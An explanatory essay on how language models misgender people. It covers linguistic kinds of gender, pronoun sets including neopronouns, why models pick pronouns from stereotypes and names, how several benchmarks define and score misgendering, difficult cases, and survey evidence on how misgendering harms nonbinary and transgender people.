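# Misgendering by language models: what it is, whom it harms, and how gender marking differs across languages

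## Gender in people, in words and in language models

Misgendering is referring to or addressing a person with gendered words that do not match that person's gender identity, as when someone writes "he" about a woman. People misgender one another by accident or on purpose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too, in summaries, translations and ordinary conversation. Anyone can be misgendered, but it happens disproportionately to transgender and nonbinary people, as Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *ProText*, which presents a collection of English texts for measuring misgendering. Transgender people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Nonbinary people have a gender identity that is not, or not only, man or woman. The wider term "gender-diverse people" covers both groups and anyone else whose gender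 identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth.

Misgendering is harder to avoid in some languages than in others. The English sentence "I am a nurse" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian speaker has to choose between *infermiera* (feminine) and *infermiere* (masculine). A machine translating the English sentence into Italian has to make the same choice, though nothing in the English indicates which is correct. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, uses this example to show how a neutral sentence becomes a gendered one.

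### Four things called gender

The word "gender" covers at least four different things, and much confusion about language models comes from sliding between them.

A person's gender identity is their own sense of their gender, which other people cannot determine by observation. Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond She and He*, imagine someone called Alex who has short hair, wears androgynous clothes, likes to lead and also to nurture, has raised levels of androgens, and identifies as a woman. Alex's gender identity cannot be inferred from the other details. "Nonbinary" is a broad term that includes people whose gender shifts over time and people who reject the notion of gender altogether. Being transgender is different from being nonbinary, and many transgender people are women or men.

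Lexical gender is gender that forms part of a word's meaning, as in "nun", "aunt" and "Mrs." A word can have lexical gender without referring to a particular person. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) gives the example "Every son loves his parents", where "son" means a male child but refers to no particular one.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that affect the form of other words, such as articles and adjectives. It applies to nouns for objects as well as people. In German, the word for "spoon" is masculine, the word for "fork" is feminine and the word for "knife" is neuter. English has lost nearly all of this system, and linguists disagree about whether the remaining distinction between "he" and "she" counts as grammatical gender.

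Attributed gender is the gender a speaker or reader assigns to the referent, the person a word or phrase refers to. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, as Cao and Daumé observe, though neither the word "cousin" nor English grammar indicates the cousin's gender.

The literature has no settled name for this last sense. Cao and Daumé put the assumption about the cousin under "social gender" and reserve "referential gender" for the gender that words express about an actual person. Other writers use "conceptual gender", some for the reader's classification of a person and others, including Jäggi and colleagues, for the meaning of a word. The term "attributed gender" is clumsier but harder to misread.

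The four do not always match. For example, German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") refers to a female person, but the noun is neuter because the diminutive ending *-chen* makes any noun neuter. German speakers do not take this to mean that girls have no gender, and they may refer to the girl as *es* ("it"), to agree with the noun, or *sie* ("she"), to match her gender.

The Italian noun *la persona*, "the person", by contrast, is feminine, but its meaning has no gender. In *Marco è una persona onesta*, "Marco is an honest person", the article and adjective are feminine even though Marco is a man. French has the same construction, and Jäggi and colleagues point out that French speakers can use it to avoid revealing a person's gender, by saying *une personne* and continuing with *elle* ("she").

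Readers often assume a nurse is a woman because of a stereotype, although the English word *nurse* has neither grammatical nor lexical gender. The word *nun* does have lexical gender, because its definition specifies a woman.

Readers assume a gender even in languages that mark it very little. Finnish and Turkish have one pronoun for "he" and "she". In an experiment that Jäggi and colleagues describe, people read a text about a person in one of these languages and then chose a picture of the person they thought it was about. They mostly chose pictures of men. A culture can also recognise genders that its grammar does not mark. Speakers of Buginese, in Indonesia, have separate nouns for five genders but use the same pronouns for all of them.

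*Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference* (Ackerman, 2019) proposes a three-tier model that connects these layers. The exemplar tier holds a person's accumulated experience of other people, including their haircuts, voices, clothes and manners. The category tier holds the groups that the person sorts others into, based partly on this experience and partly on what society teaches. Someone who grew up in a strictly binary society has two such groups, and some people fall into the gap between them. The feature tier holds grammatical labels, such as masculine and feminine, which belong to words and need not correspond to anything human.

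A reader who meets a pronoun has to check whether it matches the person it refers to. Ackerman proposes that languages differ in the tier at which this check happens. Speakers of Tsez, a language of Dagestan, go strictly by grammatical labels, while English speakers mostly go by their categories of people. For example, a sentence in which "the cowgirl" leaves "his" lasso in the kitchen jars if the scene is a farmhouse but reads normally if it is a Halloween party. If English speakers were applying a rule of grammar, the setting would make no difference. The argument rests on examples like this one, and Ackerman offers the tiers as a framework for experiments rather than a finding about how minds work. One prediction is that people who know many nonbinary people will form different categories, and so will find nonbinary people's pronouns easier to process.

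Cao and Daumé ran an experiment on which clues readers use to resolve coreference, that is, to work out which words in a text refer to the same person. They took passages from Wikipedia, picked out one pronoun and two names in each, and asked online workers which name the pronoun referred to. When they replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, accuracy fell substantially, which means that the workers had been matching the pronoun's gender to a gender they had assigned to the people. Names were another important clue. Removing words like "sister" and "Mrs." made no significant difference, but that result is weak because only about half the passages contained a gendered noun and only 3% contained a title.

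### Pronoun sets

Papadopoulos counts eight features through which the world's languages express a person's gender, on a scale from lexical gender, which involves no grammar, to masculine and feminine agreement throughout the sentence. English expresses a person's gender mostly through third-person pronouns, each of which has five forms. People who state their pronouns usually give two forms ("she/her") and sometimes all five.

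*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) compiled eleven sets of English pronouns to test language models, and *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reused the list for newer models. Six of the eleven sets are below.

| "___ slept" | "I saw ___" | "___ coat" | "The coat is ___" | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | her | her | hers | herself |
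| they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| ze | zir | zir | zirs | zirself |
| ey | em | eir | eirs | emself |

Jäggi and colleagues distinguish three uses of singular "they". It can refer to nobody in particular ("if a reader likes a book, they will want another"). Speakers can also use it to avoid revealing the gender of someone they know ("a student came to see me about their essay"). Both uses go back centuries. The third, newer use refers to a specific, named person who is nonbinary ("Sasha ate at their favourite restaurant").

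The last three rows of the table are neopronouns, newly coined third-person pronouns. Languages adopt new pronouns far less often than new nouns, so most neopronouns remain uncommon. Swedish *hen* is the main exception. Linguists discussed it in the 1960s, a children's book brought it to public attention in 2012, and the Swedish Academy added it to its official glossary in 2015. No single neopronoun has become standard in English. Some people have resisted proposals to settle on one form because they value the choice as a way to describe themselves, while others suspect that the variety keeps any one form from becoming common.

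A person's pronouns do not necessarily indicate their gender identity. Hossain and colleagues stress that someone who goes by "she" may be nonbinary, and that someone who goes by "xe" need not be. Some people use more than one set of pronouns. Once someone has stated their pronouns, a writer can use them without knowing the person's gender identity.

### How a language model picks a pronoun

A language model is a program for continuing text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next:

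P(next token | all the text so far)

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces whole essays this way.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text. At each point they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable next time. The model comes to reproduce patterns in what people have written, including that "nurse" tends to appear with "she". Later training, on instructions and on human judgements of good answers, changes the probabilities but not the token-by-token procedure.

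In an invented example, a model continuing "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability of 0.6, "he" 0.2 and "they" 0.1. A program that picks tokens at random in proportion to these probabilities will write "she" about six times in ten. One that always picks the most probable token will write "she" every time, even though the tilt towards "she" in the training text was only moderate.

Researchers can measure the tilt directly. Hossain and colleagues put each of their eleven candidates into a gap in a sentence and took the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Loss is a number that falls as probability rises. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun and counted how often they chose the feminine one.

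Neopronouns are rare in training data. In C4, a large collection of web pages on which developers have trained models, Hossain and colleagues counted about 553 million documents containing "he", 348 million containing "she" and 2.5 million containing "xe". Even the small counts for neopronouns are inflated, because many of the matches are not pronouns. One document containing the neopronoun "co", for example, was an advertisement for a sign company in Colorado. Tang and colleagues add that models often split neopronouns into fragments, which makes them harder to learn. A model will therefore seldom produce a neopronoun unless the preceding text contains one. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of German, found that models almost never produced the neopronouns *xier* and *en* unprompted, but did much better once the context had stated them.

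So the earlier text matters a great deal, and it usually contains several clues at once, including names. When the prompt had just given a person's pronouns as "she", the older models in Hossain and colleagues' test chose correctly 91% of the time if the name was typically female and 44% if it was typically male. *PaPaformer* (2025) shows the same conflict in very small models that write children's stories. Every model continued "There was a little girl" with "She", but when the prompt was "There was a little girl named Timmy", one of them went on to write about what "he" wanted.

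Job titles and forms of address can also lead a model to choose a gendered pronoun. In April 2025 Kotek and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite short texts in a new style. Where the original had no gendered pronoun, the models tended to add "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. One text referred to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout, and the rewritten version changed this to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation.

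A model's choice of pronoun can also depend on words that carry no information about the person's gender. Kumar and colleagues gave models a sentence in which a mechanic tells a customer about a finished repair, with a gap for the mechanic's pronoun. They then added a sentence before it about the customer's car, using "her" or "his" for the customer. The customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's, but across the models in the study it became the best predictor of the pronoun in the gap, and the link with occupational stereotypes weakened or vanished. It is therefore risky to infer what a model "believes" about mechanics from one isolated sentence.

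A stated pronoun is, for a human reader, a different kind of evidence from a name or a job, because it settles the matter. For a model it is more text. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the statement will outweigh the hints; that depends on what the model has learned, and training can push either way. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that Claude 4 often changed a pronoun to fit the apparent gender of the person, as if repairing a mistake. The whole difficulty fits into one English sentence, in which the name makes "she" likely and the context states "he":

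"Katherine, whose pronouns are he and him, rang the garage to say that ___ would be late."

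## What counts as misgendering by a language model

If a model fills the gap in the sentence about Katherine with "she", most people would call that misgendering. But the sentence includes only Katherine's pronouns, which do not determine a person's gender identity. "She" is wrong because Katherine has told people which pronouns to use and the model has used a different one. Most tests of language models use stated pronouns as a proxy for gender identity in this way, and some of the disagreement over what to count as misgendering comes from this.

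### The parts of the definition

Misgendering requires a person, a gendered expression that refers to or addresses that person, and a mismatch between the expression and the person's gender.

Whether a pronoun misgenders someone depends on whom it refers to, and both human labellers and software can easily get this wrong. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MisgenderMender*, published 3,790 social media posts, video comments and machine-written texts about 30 transgender and nonbinary public figures, with labels for whether each text misgenders its subject. In an early round, the online workers labelling the texts marked one post as misgendering an actor because it contained "she", which referred to somebody else. The researchers rewrote the instructions and discarded the first labels. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared automatic and human checks of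 what models write. One automatic check looks only at the first pronoun in the model's text. It flagged a passage about a dietitian who goes by "he" because "them" came first, although "them" referred to things that people write down.

The gendered expression is often a pronoun in English, but it can also be a title or a noun such as "salesman". In many other languages it can be the ending of a verb or adjective.

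Here, a person's gender means their gender identity. Some people reject that standard, but their objection is about speakers' obligations to one another and does not change what "misgendering" means.

When the speaker is a machine, the information it had also matters. If a manager's email refers to Sam, a woman, as "he", and a model keeps the "he" in its summary, the summary misgenders Sam, but the model has followed the only information available. If the email gives no clue to Sam's gender and the model writes "she", the pronoun is correct, but the model had no grounds for choosing it.

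A language model misgenders someone when it uses gendered words that don't fit that person. Whether the words fit the context is a separate question. A gender mistake is a wrong gendered form where the context states the person's gender or pronouns, and a gender assumption is a gendered form where the context gives no information about the person's gender. Researchers usually have only the context to go on, so they count mistakes and assumptions.

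### How researchers turn the definition into rules

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) defines misgendering as referring to someone with words that do not match their "chosen identity". These words include nouns and inflections as well as pronouns. Kotek and colleagues write "gender identity", which avoids suggesting that people choose their gender. They also use a separate term, "gendering", for assuming a person's gender when the text does not indicate it.

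The formal rule that Subramonian and colleagues use does not mention identity at all. The context gives a person's pronoun set, *y*. The model then refers to that person with a pronoun from some set *ŷ*. The model has misgendered the person if

*ŷ* ≠ *y*

and a text with no pronoun counts as correct. A computer can apply this rule, but it ignores every gendered word that is not a pronoun.

Sitaram and colleagues, who tested machine-written summaries of meetings, turned their definition into two yes-or-no scores:

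- **Gender Mistake** is 1 if the summary uses the wrong gender for someone whose gender the transcript specifies, and 0 otherwise.
- **Gender Assumption** is 1 if the summary gives someone a gender when the transcript mentions none, and 0 otherwise.

A summary with five mistakes scores the same as a summary with one. Both people and a language model, GPT-4o, scored the summaries, but GPT-4o's instructions were narrower than the definitions. Under those instructions, a mistake is a case where the transcript gives a "specific gender (male/female)" and the summary gives a different one. If the transcript identifies a participant as nonbinary and the summary calls them "he", GPT-4o could therefore record neither a mistake nor an assumption. The instructions don't count "he" as a mistake because the transcript specifies neither male nor female, and it isn't an assumption because the transcript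 does specify a gender.

The team instructed the model to begin each summary by naming all the participants and specifying their gender, although in some of the transcripts a participant's gender had deliberately been left open. The model may have made some of the assumptions that the team counted only because it was told to specify a gender.

Kotek and colleagues' test material consists of texts for a model to summarise or rewrite, so their policy is a list of permitted changes. A model may:

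- use pronouns that agree with gender cues in the original, such as its own gendered pronouns
- use no pronouns
- use gender-neutral pronouns.

It may not:

- add a gendered pronoun that the original lacks, which they call gendering
- change a gendered noun or pronoun so that it refers to a different gender, which they call misgendering.

This is stricter than ordinary usage in one respect. If a text mentions "Mrs. Thompson" without any pronoun and the model writes "she", the change counts as gendering. But "Mrs." has lexical gender, and most readers would say the text had already given her gender. The policy is also unclear where the original has "they". Kotek and colleagues treat "they" as giving no information about gender, so they count a change to "she" as gendering in their figures, but they also describe one such change as misgendering. The change is a gender mistake if "they" is the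 person's stated pronoun, and an assumption if the writer merely didn't know the person's gender. A reader can't tell which error has occurred, because the sample texts don't include the reason for using "they".

The labelling rules in *MisgenderMender* cover more words. Under them, misgendering includes any pronoun a person has not listed, as well as "Mr." or "woman" for somebody who uses neutral pronouns. The table shows how the four sets of rules label the same outputs.

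| Output | Sitaram and colleagues | Kotek and colleagues | Subramonian and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" for someone who goes by "he" | gender mistake | not allowed | misgendering | misgendering |
| "she" for someone of unknown gender | gender assumption | not allowed | outside the test | outside the test |
| "they" for someone who goes by "he" | misgendering by definition, unclear in the scores | allowed, with a reservation | misgendering | misgendering |
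| the name repeated, with no pronoun | not addressed | allowed | correct | not misgendering |
| "girl" for someone who goes by "he" | gender mistake | not allowed | recorded separately | misgendering |

### Neutral wording, missing pronouns and other gendered words

The rules differ most on using "they" for a person who goes by "he" or "she". Although "they" doesn't attribute a wrong gender to anyone, Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that using it for someone who has explicitly asked for a gendered pronoun is a known slight against transgender and nonbinary people, and they propose amending their policy for any test that includes such a case. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) notes that among speakers who use singular "they" most broadly, a person's known preference largely determines the pronoun. By that standard, a model can use "they" for a stranger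 but not for Katherine, who has asked for "he".

A model can also use neutral wording selectively. Kotek and colleagues found a few examples in which the model changed "he" to "they" for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. They saw this only where the pronoun went against the job's stereotype or the job had no strong stereotype. Each change is fairly harmless on its own, but changing only the unexpected pronouns treats them as errors.

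Avoiding pronouns raises a similar problem. Subramonian and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 70B tended to repeat the name or job title of people who go by "xe", while using other people's pronouns correctly. Repeating a name is not a mistake in itself, so this fault appears only when someone compares how the model writes about different people. But some people want writers to avoid pronouns. *What about em?* (2023) surveyed people about how machine translation should handle their pronouns. The most popular answer was to translate to an equivalent pronoun, but there was no consensus, and many respondents leaned towards solutions that leave gender out. Avoiding pronouns is an error when a model does it only for people who want their pronouns used.

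Nouns and titles can misgender someone, as pronouns can. One of the models that Subramonian and colleagues tested wrote that Elizabeth is a girl, although the context gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his". The researchers recorded such words separately and were reluctant to call them all misgendering, because people who use the same pronouns may accept different nouns. This caution is reasonable, but in Elizabeth's case only the name supported "girl".

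Kinship terms and other mentions of a partner can lead a model to assume that a couple is a man and a woman. When a text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", a model in Kotek and colleagues' test changed this to "her husband". In another text, the author appeared only as "I", gave no gender, and was about to marry a woman called Kelsey. The model referred to the author as "an honest man".

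Former names are a borderline case. Many transgender people stop using their birth name, which is then often called a deadname. Using it usually misgenders the person, because readers take most first names as masculine or feminine. Hossain and colleagues' automatic check counted any use of a birth name that differs from the current name as misgendering, a rule that also covers performers who merely took a stage name. Using a former name should count as misgendering only when the name signals the wrong gender, though it may be seriously discourteous in other cases.

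### Stereotypes, hostility and the equation of gender with sex

A model can hold a gender stereotype without misgendering anyone. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave models phrases in the style of a schoolchild and asked for the writer's age and gender. The models' answers, "girl", "boy" or "non-binary", show which phrases they associate with which gender. But the writer is hypothetical, so the answers don't misgender anyone. A model that applies the same association to an actual child is assuming that child's gender.

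Misgendering is also distinct from hostility towards transgender people, and software that looks for hostility misses most misgendering. Hossain and colleagues ran their collection through Perspective, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity. It flagged none of the 263 machine-written texts that misgendered someone, because their tone was polite and formal. In the social media posts and comments, it found misgendering only where there was other abuse as well. Text can also be hostile without misgendering anyone. An article can use a transgender woman's correct pronouns throughout while arguing that nobody like her should be allowed to teach. Likewise, the labellers ruled that an unfriendly post asking whether a transgender man should use the women's changing room did not misgender him. GPT-4 had labelled the post as misgendering because of what the question implied, but the labellers'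 ruling fits the definition, since no gendered word in the post refers to him.

The equation of gender with biological sex comes from what a model has learned about the words "man" and "woman". Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, audited 16 openly available models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families for this equation. They gave each model ten openings, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and measured the probability of seven continuations, including "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and "nonbinary". Five of the openings used characteristics usually considered male, and five used characteristics usually considered female.

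Every model always gave its highest probability to either "a man" or "a woman". Hafner and colleagues then scored each model by how much more probable it made the conventional pairings than the unconventional ones, on a logarithmic scale. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to 3.22 for one with 47 billion. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between size and score was 0.89 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly).

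This finding is less surprising given that most writing about testosterone concerns men, and a larger model predicts such writing more accurately. Hafner and colleagues' comparison with random nouns is more informative. They measured the probability that models assigned to the person "being" one of 47 unrelated things, such as a windscreen or a courthouse. One T5 model gave all five terms for gender-diverse people a lower probability than the typical random noun, and Mixtral did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", an Indigenous North American term. Long or rare words get low probabilities anyway, because the model has to produce them in several pieces. The researchers chose nouns of 9 to 13 letters, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

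They also tested openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with the names of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the terms for gender-diverse people shifted the models towards mental illnesses and away from physical ones. All these tests were in English, and the newest models tested date from 2024.

None of this is misgendering, since "the person who has testosterone" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. It can lead to misgendering, for instance when a model reads that a woman has had prostate surgery and starts calling her "he". It can also do harm even when a model uses the right pronouns throughout. Hafner and colleagues worry, for example, that a medical system might blame a nonbinary patient's physical symptoms on mental illness. Remedies for stereotypes don't necessarily help. A well-known 2016 method for removing gender bias from word representations broke the link between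 "woman" and "homemaker" but deliberately kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer.

### Hard cases

People may have any number of pronoun sets, including none, as *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022) points out. Some regard their sets as equal, some change with the context, and some welcome a switch within one sentence. In the survey of nonbinary people in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), 84% used "they", 26% "she" and 16% "he", so some used more than one set. If someone goes by "she" and "they", either is correct unless the person has said more about which to use. The formal rule should therefore treat *y* as a collection of sets and count an error only if *ŷ* is outside it. For someone who uses no pronouns, the collection is empty, so any pronoun is an error and only repeating the name is correct.

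Suppose a transgender woman is out to her friends but not at work, and she asks a model to draft a message to her whole office that refers to her in the third person. "He" does not match her gender identity, so it technically meets the definition of misgendering. But it is the word she uses at work, and "she" would out her to her colleagues. The model should write "he", and this is not an error, because the person's wishes for the occasion decide which word to use. Some of the 33 gender-diverse people whom Hossain and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of flexibility, such as neopronouns in LGBTQ+ spaces and "they" elsewhere, and respondents raised the danger of software outing people.

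A model that accurately reproduces a quotation containing the wrong pronoun has not misgendered anyone, though the speaker may have. Changing the pronoun silently would misreport what the speaker said. Hossain and colleagues' labellers took this view of a post that quoted a sentence about an actor's transition in order to discuss it. The exception covers only the quoted words. If a witness said "He left at nine" about a woman and the model paraphrases the statement, it should write that, according to the witness, she left at nine, because the pronoun is now part of the model's own wording.

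For most historical figures, the record of how they lived and described themselves is ample evidence of their gender, so calling Napoleon "he" is not an assumption. The choice is harder when the record is divided. Hafner and colleagues mention Herculine Barbin, an intersex person born in France in 1838, whose body did not fit the categories of male or female and whose "true" sex doctors and lawyers debated. A model should follow such a person's own usage if it survives. If it does not, nobody can show that a particular pronoun is wrong, but a confident "he" or "she" is still an assumption, so using the person's name is safer.

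Hossain and colleagues told their labellers not to count wrong terms that refer only to someone's past. That makes sense for a sentence like "I used to think of her as a man", which reports an old belief. As a general rule for living people, it is too lenient, because it would excuse "he" in every sentence about a transgender woman's childhood. Their survey respondents wanted systems to strictly follow people's current preferences, which normally cover a person's whole life.

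A language model can't misgender a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes in the full sense, because he isn't a real person. Calling Holmes "she" is still a gender mistake, because it contradicts the books. If an author has left a character's gender open, "she" is an assumption. The same reasoning applies to the invented people in most test sentences, including Katherine, though these tests can show how a model would be likely to treat a real person in the same position.

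### Intent and luck

When people misgender someone, their intent makes a large difference. *Beyond Offense*, a law review article, calls deliberate misgendering "an act of hostility", and anti-discrimination laws in some American states prohibit misgendering that is intentional and repeated. But misgendering without hostility is common. *The State of Singular They* opens with a 2021 magazine headline reporting that the singer Demi Lovato, who then went by "they", had thanked a fellow musician for correcting a photographer "who misgendered her". The headline writer was evidently on Lovato's side but also misgendered Lovato by writing "her".

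The definition therefore leaves out intent, so a language model can misgender someone whether or not it has intentions. Intent still matters for deciding who is responsible. To obtain difficult test cases, Hossain and colleagues instructed models to write about public figures using terms of the wrong gender. About a quarter of the resulting texts misgendered those people, but the models had been instructed to do so. If a user gives the same instruction to mock a colleague, the hostility comes from the user. If a developer knows that a product often misgenders people and releases it anyway, the fault is closer to negligence.

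The remaining case is a correct guess. Suppose a message is signed "Katherine" and contains no other clue to the writer's gender. A model refers to her as "she", and she is a woman. She has not been misgendered, but the output still counts as a failure under the Gender Assumption score, which depends on the evidence in the text and not on her actual gender. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), which presents a system for rewriting English with singular "they", also calls inferring people's unstated pronouns an "anti-goal".

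The case for counting a correct guess as an error is that the model would have written the same pronoun about a Katherine for whom it was wrong. If names predicted pronouns correctly for 98 people in 100, a model that always relied on names would misgender the other two, and gender-diverse people would be heavily over-represented among those it misgendered. A correct guess is therefore an error of method, though it doesn't harm the person described. How much effort should go into preventing such errors depends on the alternatives. In English the model can easily write "they" or repeat the name, but it has no equally easy option when it has to translate "I am a nurse" into Italian.

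## How misgendering harms people, and whether a machine's error does the same

Researchers generally assume that misgendering harms people. Sitaram and colleagues, for instance, write that continuous misgendering could lead to depression, suicidality and dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or treatment by others. That claim applies to language models only if people often misgender gender-diverse people, misgendering is associated with distress, misgendering causes at least some of that distress, and a wrong pronoun from a machine works in much the same way as one from a person. The evidence for these conditions gets weaker in the order listed.

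### How common misgendering is

Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, analysed the answers of 1,091 nonbinary people aged 14 and over to a 2019 survey. Participants reported how often people misgendered them by using incorrect names, pronouns or other gendered language. Among the nonbinary participants, 59% said daily, 30% said weekly or monthly, and 11% said yearly or less. Transgender participants who identified as men or women reported less frequent misgendering, with 25% saying daily and 31% saying yearly or less.

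That difference makes sense. Strangers often recognise a transgender man as a man, but they hardly ever guess that someone is nonbinary, so nonbinary people usually have to tell others first. Among nonbinary participants who had asked others to change pronouns, 76% of those who went by "they" alone reported daily misgendering, compared with only 14% of the 50 who went by "he" alone. Daily misgendering was also more common among those under 25 (64%) than among those over 50 (34%). About 40% of the participants who had received all the medical treatment they wanted still reported daily misgendering.

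These percentages describe people who chose to answer. The survey team recruited online, at Pride festivals and through community contacts, and asked about misgendering only in the hour-long version of the questionnaire. People who are very bothered by misgendering may be more willing to spend the hour, which would raise the percentages. But daily misgendering would still be common even if the true figure were well below 59%.

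Misgendering also happens outside North America. In *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone*, Mangwegape, Manyedi and Molato (2024) interviewed 15 people in Botswana's capital by telephone. They recruited participants through an advocacy organisation, so the interviews can't show how common misgendering is. Participants said that relatives, community members and health workers often used the wrong pronouns.

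### Misgendering and distress

In the Canadian survey, 58% of participants said that misgendering made them very or quite upset. Another 25% felt neutral, and 17% were not that upset or not upset at all.

Interviews give a better idea of what the distress consists of. *Burned out by the binary* (2024) draws on conversations with 29 nonbinary workers in the United States, aged 20 to 42. One said that misgendering "feels like a scratch every time it happens". Another worked in a team with high turnover and no longer bothered with introductions, because correcting each new colleague was exhausting. A third kept having to comfort coworkers who apologised profusely after a slip, and came to feel unable to ask for the right pronouns. A care worker described putting annoyance aside all day because the job was to be supportive. Someone who had worked in retail remembered letting customers steal after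 being called "girly" that morning.

The researchers interpret these accounts as burnout, which has three parts: exhaustion, detachment from work and colleagues, and a declining ability to do the job. They hadn't planned to study burnout, but they added questions about it after early participants kept bringing it up, so later participants were prompted to make the connection. The interviews are convincing about how misgendering wears some people down, but they can't show how many people this happens to. The same is true of the Gaborone interviews, in which one transgender woman said that "nothing hurts like being misgendered" and another participant described being constantly on guard against it.

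Minority stress theory is the usual explanation of why such small events could matter. The psychologist Ilan Meyer set it out in 2003 to explain why gay, lesbian and bisexual people have worse health on average than heterosexual people, and Testa and colleagues extended it to gender minorities in 2015. According to the theory, members of a stigmatised group face stress from the stigma on top of the stresses everyone has. Some of these added stressors are distal, meaning that they come from outside, such as discrimination or a colleague's wrong pronoun. Others are proximal, meaning that they occur within the person, such as expecting the next incident, hiding one's identity, suppressing annoyance, or coming to believe what the stigma implies. Dreading a wrong pronoun before every meeting is therefore a significant stress, even though a single wrong pronoun may be a minor event. The theory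 also predicts that support, particularly from people who share the stigma, reduces the effect.

Several surveys fit the theory. *Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* reports that, among 610 people in the United States and Canada, those who experienced more misgendering and invalidation had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Huffman and colleagues surveyed 263 gender-diverse people in the United States about work. According to the summary in *Exposure to Inclusive Language and Well Being at Work Among Transgender Employees* (2022), people whose coworkers used the right pronouns and titles tended to feel more supported, and those who felt more supported tended to be more satisfied with their jobs and lives.

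The surveys are less consistent about which kind of distress accompanies misgendering. McLemore's 2018 study of mostly binary transgender people found that more frequent misgendering went with more depression and stress, but not with more anxiety. Jacobsen and colleagues, who summarise that study, found in their own raw figures that misgendering went with anxiety, depression and lower wellbeing. Still, the link between misgendering and some kind of distress is about as well established as surveys of volunteers can make it.

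### Whether misgendering causes the distress

A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once, can't distinguish between several explanations of that link. Misgendering may cause anxiety, or anxiety may make people notice and remember more misgendering. Something else may also produce both. An unsafe home, for example, makes people anxious and leads them to hide their gender, so others use the wrong words for them. The Canadian data give this last explanation some support: 84% of participants who always had to change their name or pronouns depending on the company they were in reported daily misgendering, against 24% of those who never had to.

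Jacobsen and colleagues dealt with this problem by statistically holding other characteristics constant. They chose these using a diagram of what they thought caused what. The characteristics included age, income, disability, medical treatment, how often strangers could tell that the person was transgender, social support, and a sense of belonging among other nonbinary people. The table shows how the average scores of people who reported less frequent misgendering differed from those of people who reported it daily. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

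| Frequency, compared with daily | Anxiety (0–20) | Depression (0–30) | Wellbeing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly, unadjusted | −0.80* | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Weekly or monthly, adjusted | −0.56* | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Yearly or less, unadjusted | −1.66* | −2.38* | +0.18* |
| Yearly or less, adjusted | −0.73 | −0.42 | +0.03 |

Before adjustment, people who rarely experienced misgendering scored 1.66 points (0.44 standard deviations) lower on anxiety, a moderate difference. After adjustment, only one of the six differences was significant, and it was 0.15 standard deviations. With six comparisons, it would not be surprising for one to be significant by chance.

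Misgendering may still affect depression. Only 118 people reported being misgendered yearly or less, so the estimates for them are imprecise. Their adjusted depression score could plausibly be anywhere from two points lower to one point higher than that of people who reported being misgendered daily.

Adjusting for social support may also have removed part of the effect. Suppose someone's friends start using the right pronouns, and the person then feels more supported and less depressed. Some of the benefit came through that support, so holding support constant hides it. But supportive friends also help in ways unrelated to pronouns, and without the adjustment that help would be counted as an effect of pronouns. A single survey can't show how much each of these affects the result.

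Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that depression scores were so high throughout the sample that misgendering couldn't predict them well. This isn't very convincing, because the scores had a standard deviation of 6.6 on a 30-point scale and misgendering did predict them before the adjustment. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the distress is intense right after an incident and then fades.

Sitaram and colleagues cite this survey for their statement about depression, dysphoria and suicidality. The statement matches the article's introduction, which summarises earlier research, but not the survey's adjusted results. Suicidality was not among the survey's outcomes.

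Research on chosen names and pronouns approaches the question from the other side, by asking whether people do better when others get the words right. Garcia, Toomey and Abreu (2026), in *Patterns of Pronoun Affirmation Across Social Contexts and Opportunities for Resilience*, used a 2022 survey of 319 transgender and nonbinary people aged 13 to 22, whom a commercial survey company had recruited. The participants answered yes or no to whether they could go by their chosen pronouns at home, at school in person, at school online, with friends and with extended family. A clustering procedure then sorted them into three groups:

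- 27% could use their pronouns mainly with friends
- 56% could use them in most places outside the family
- 17% could use them nearly everywhere.

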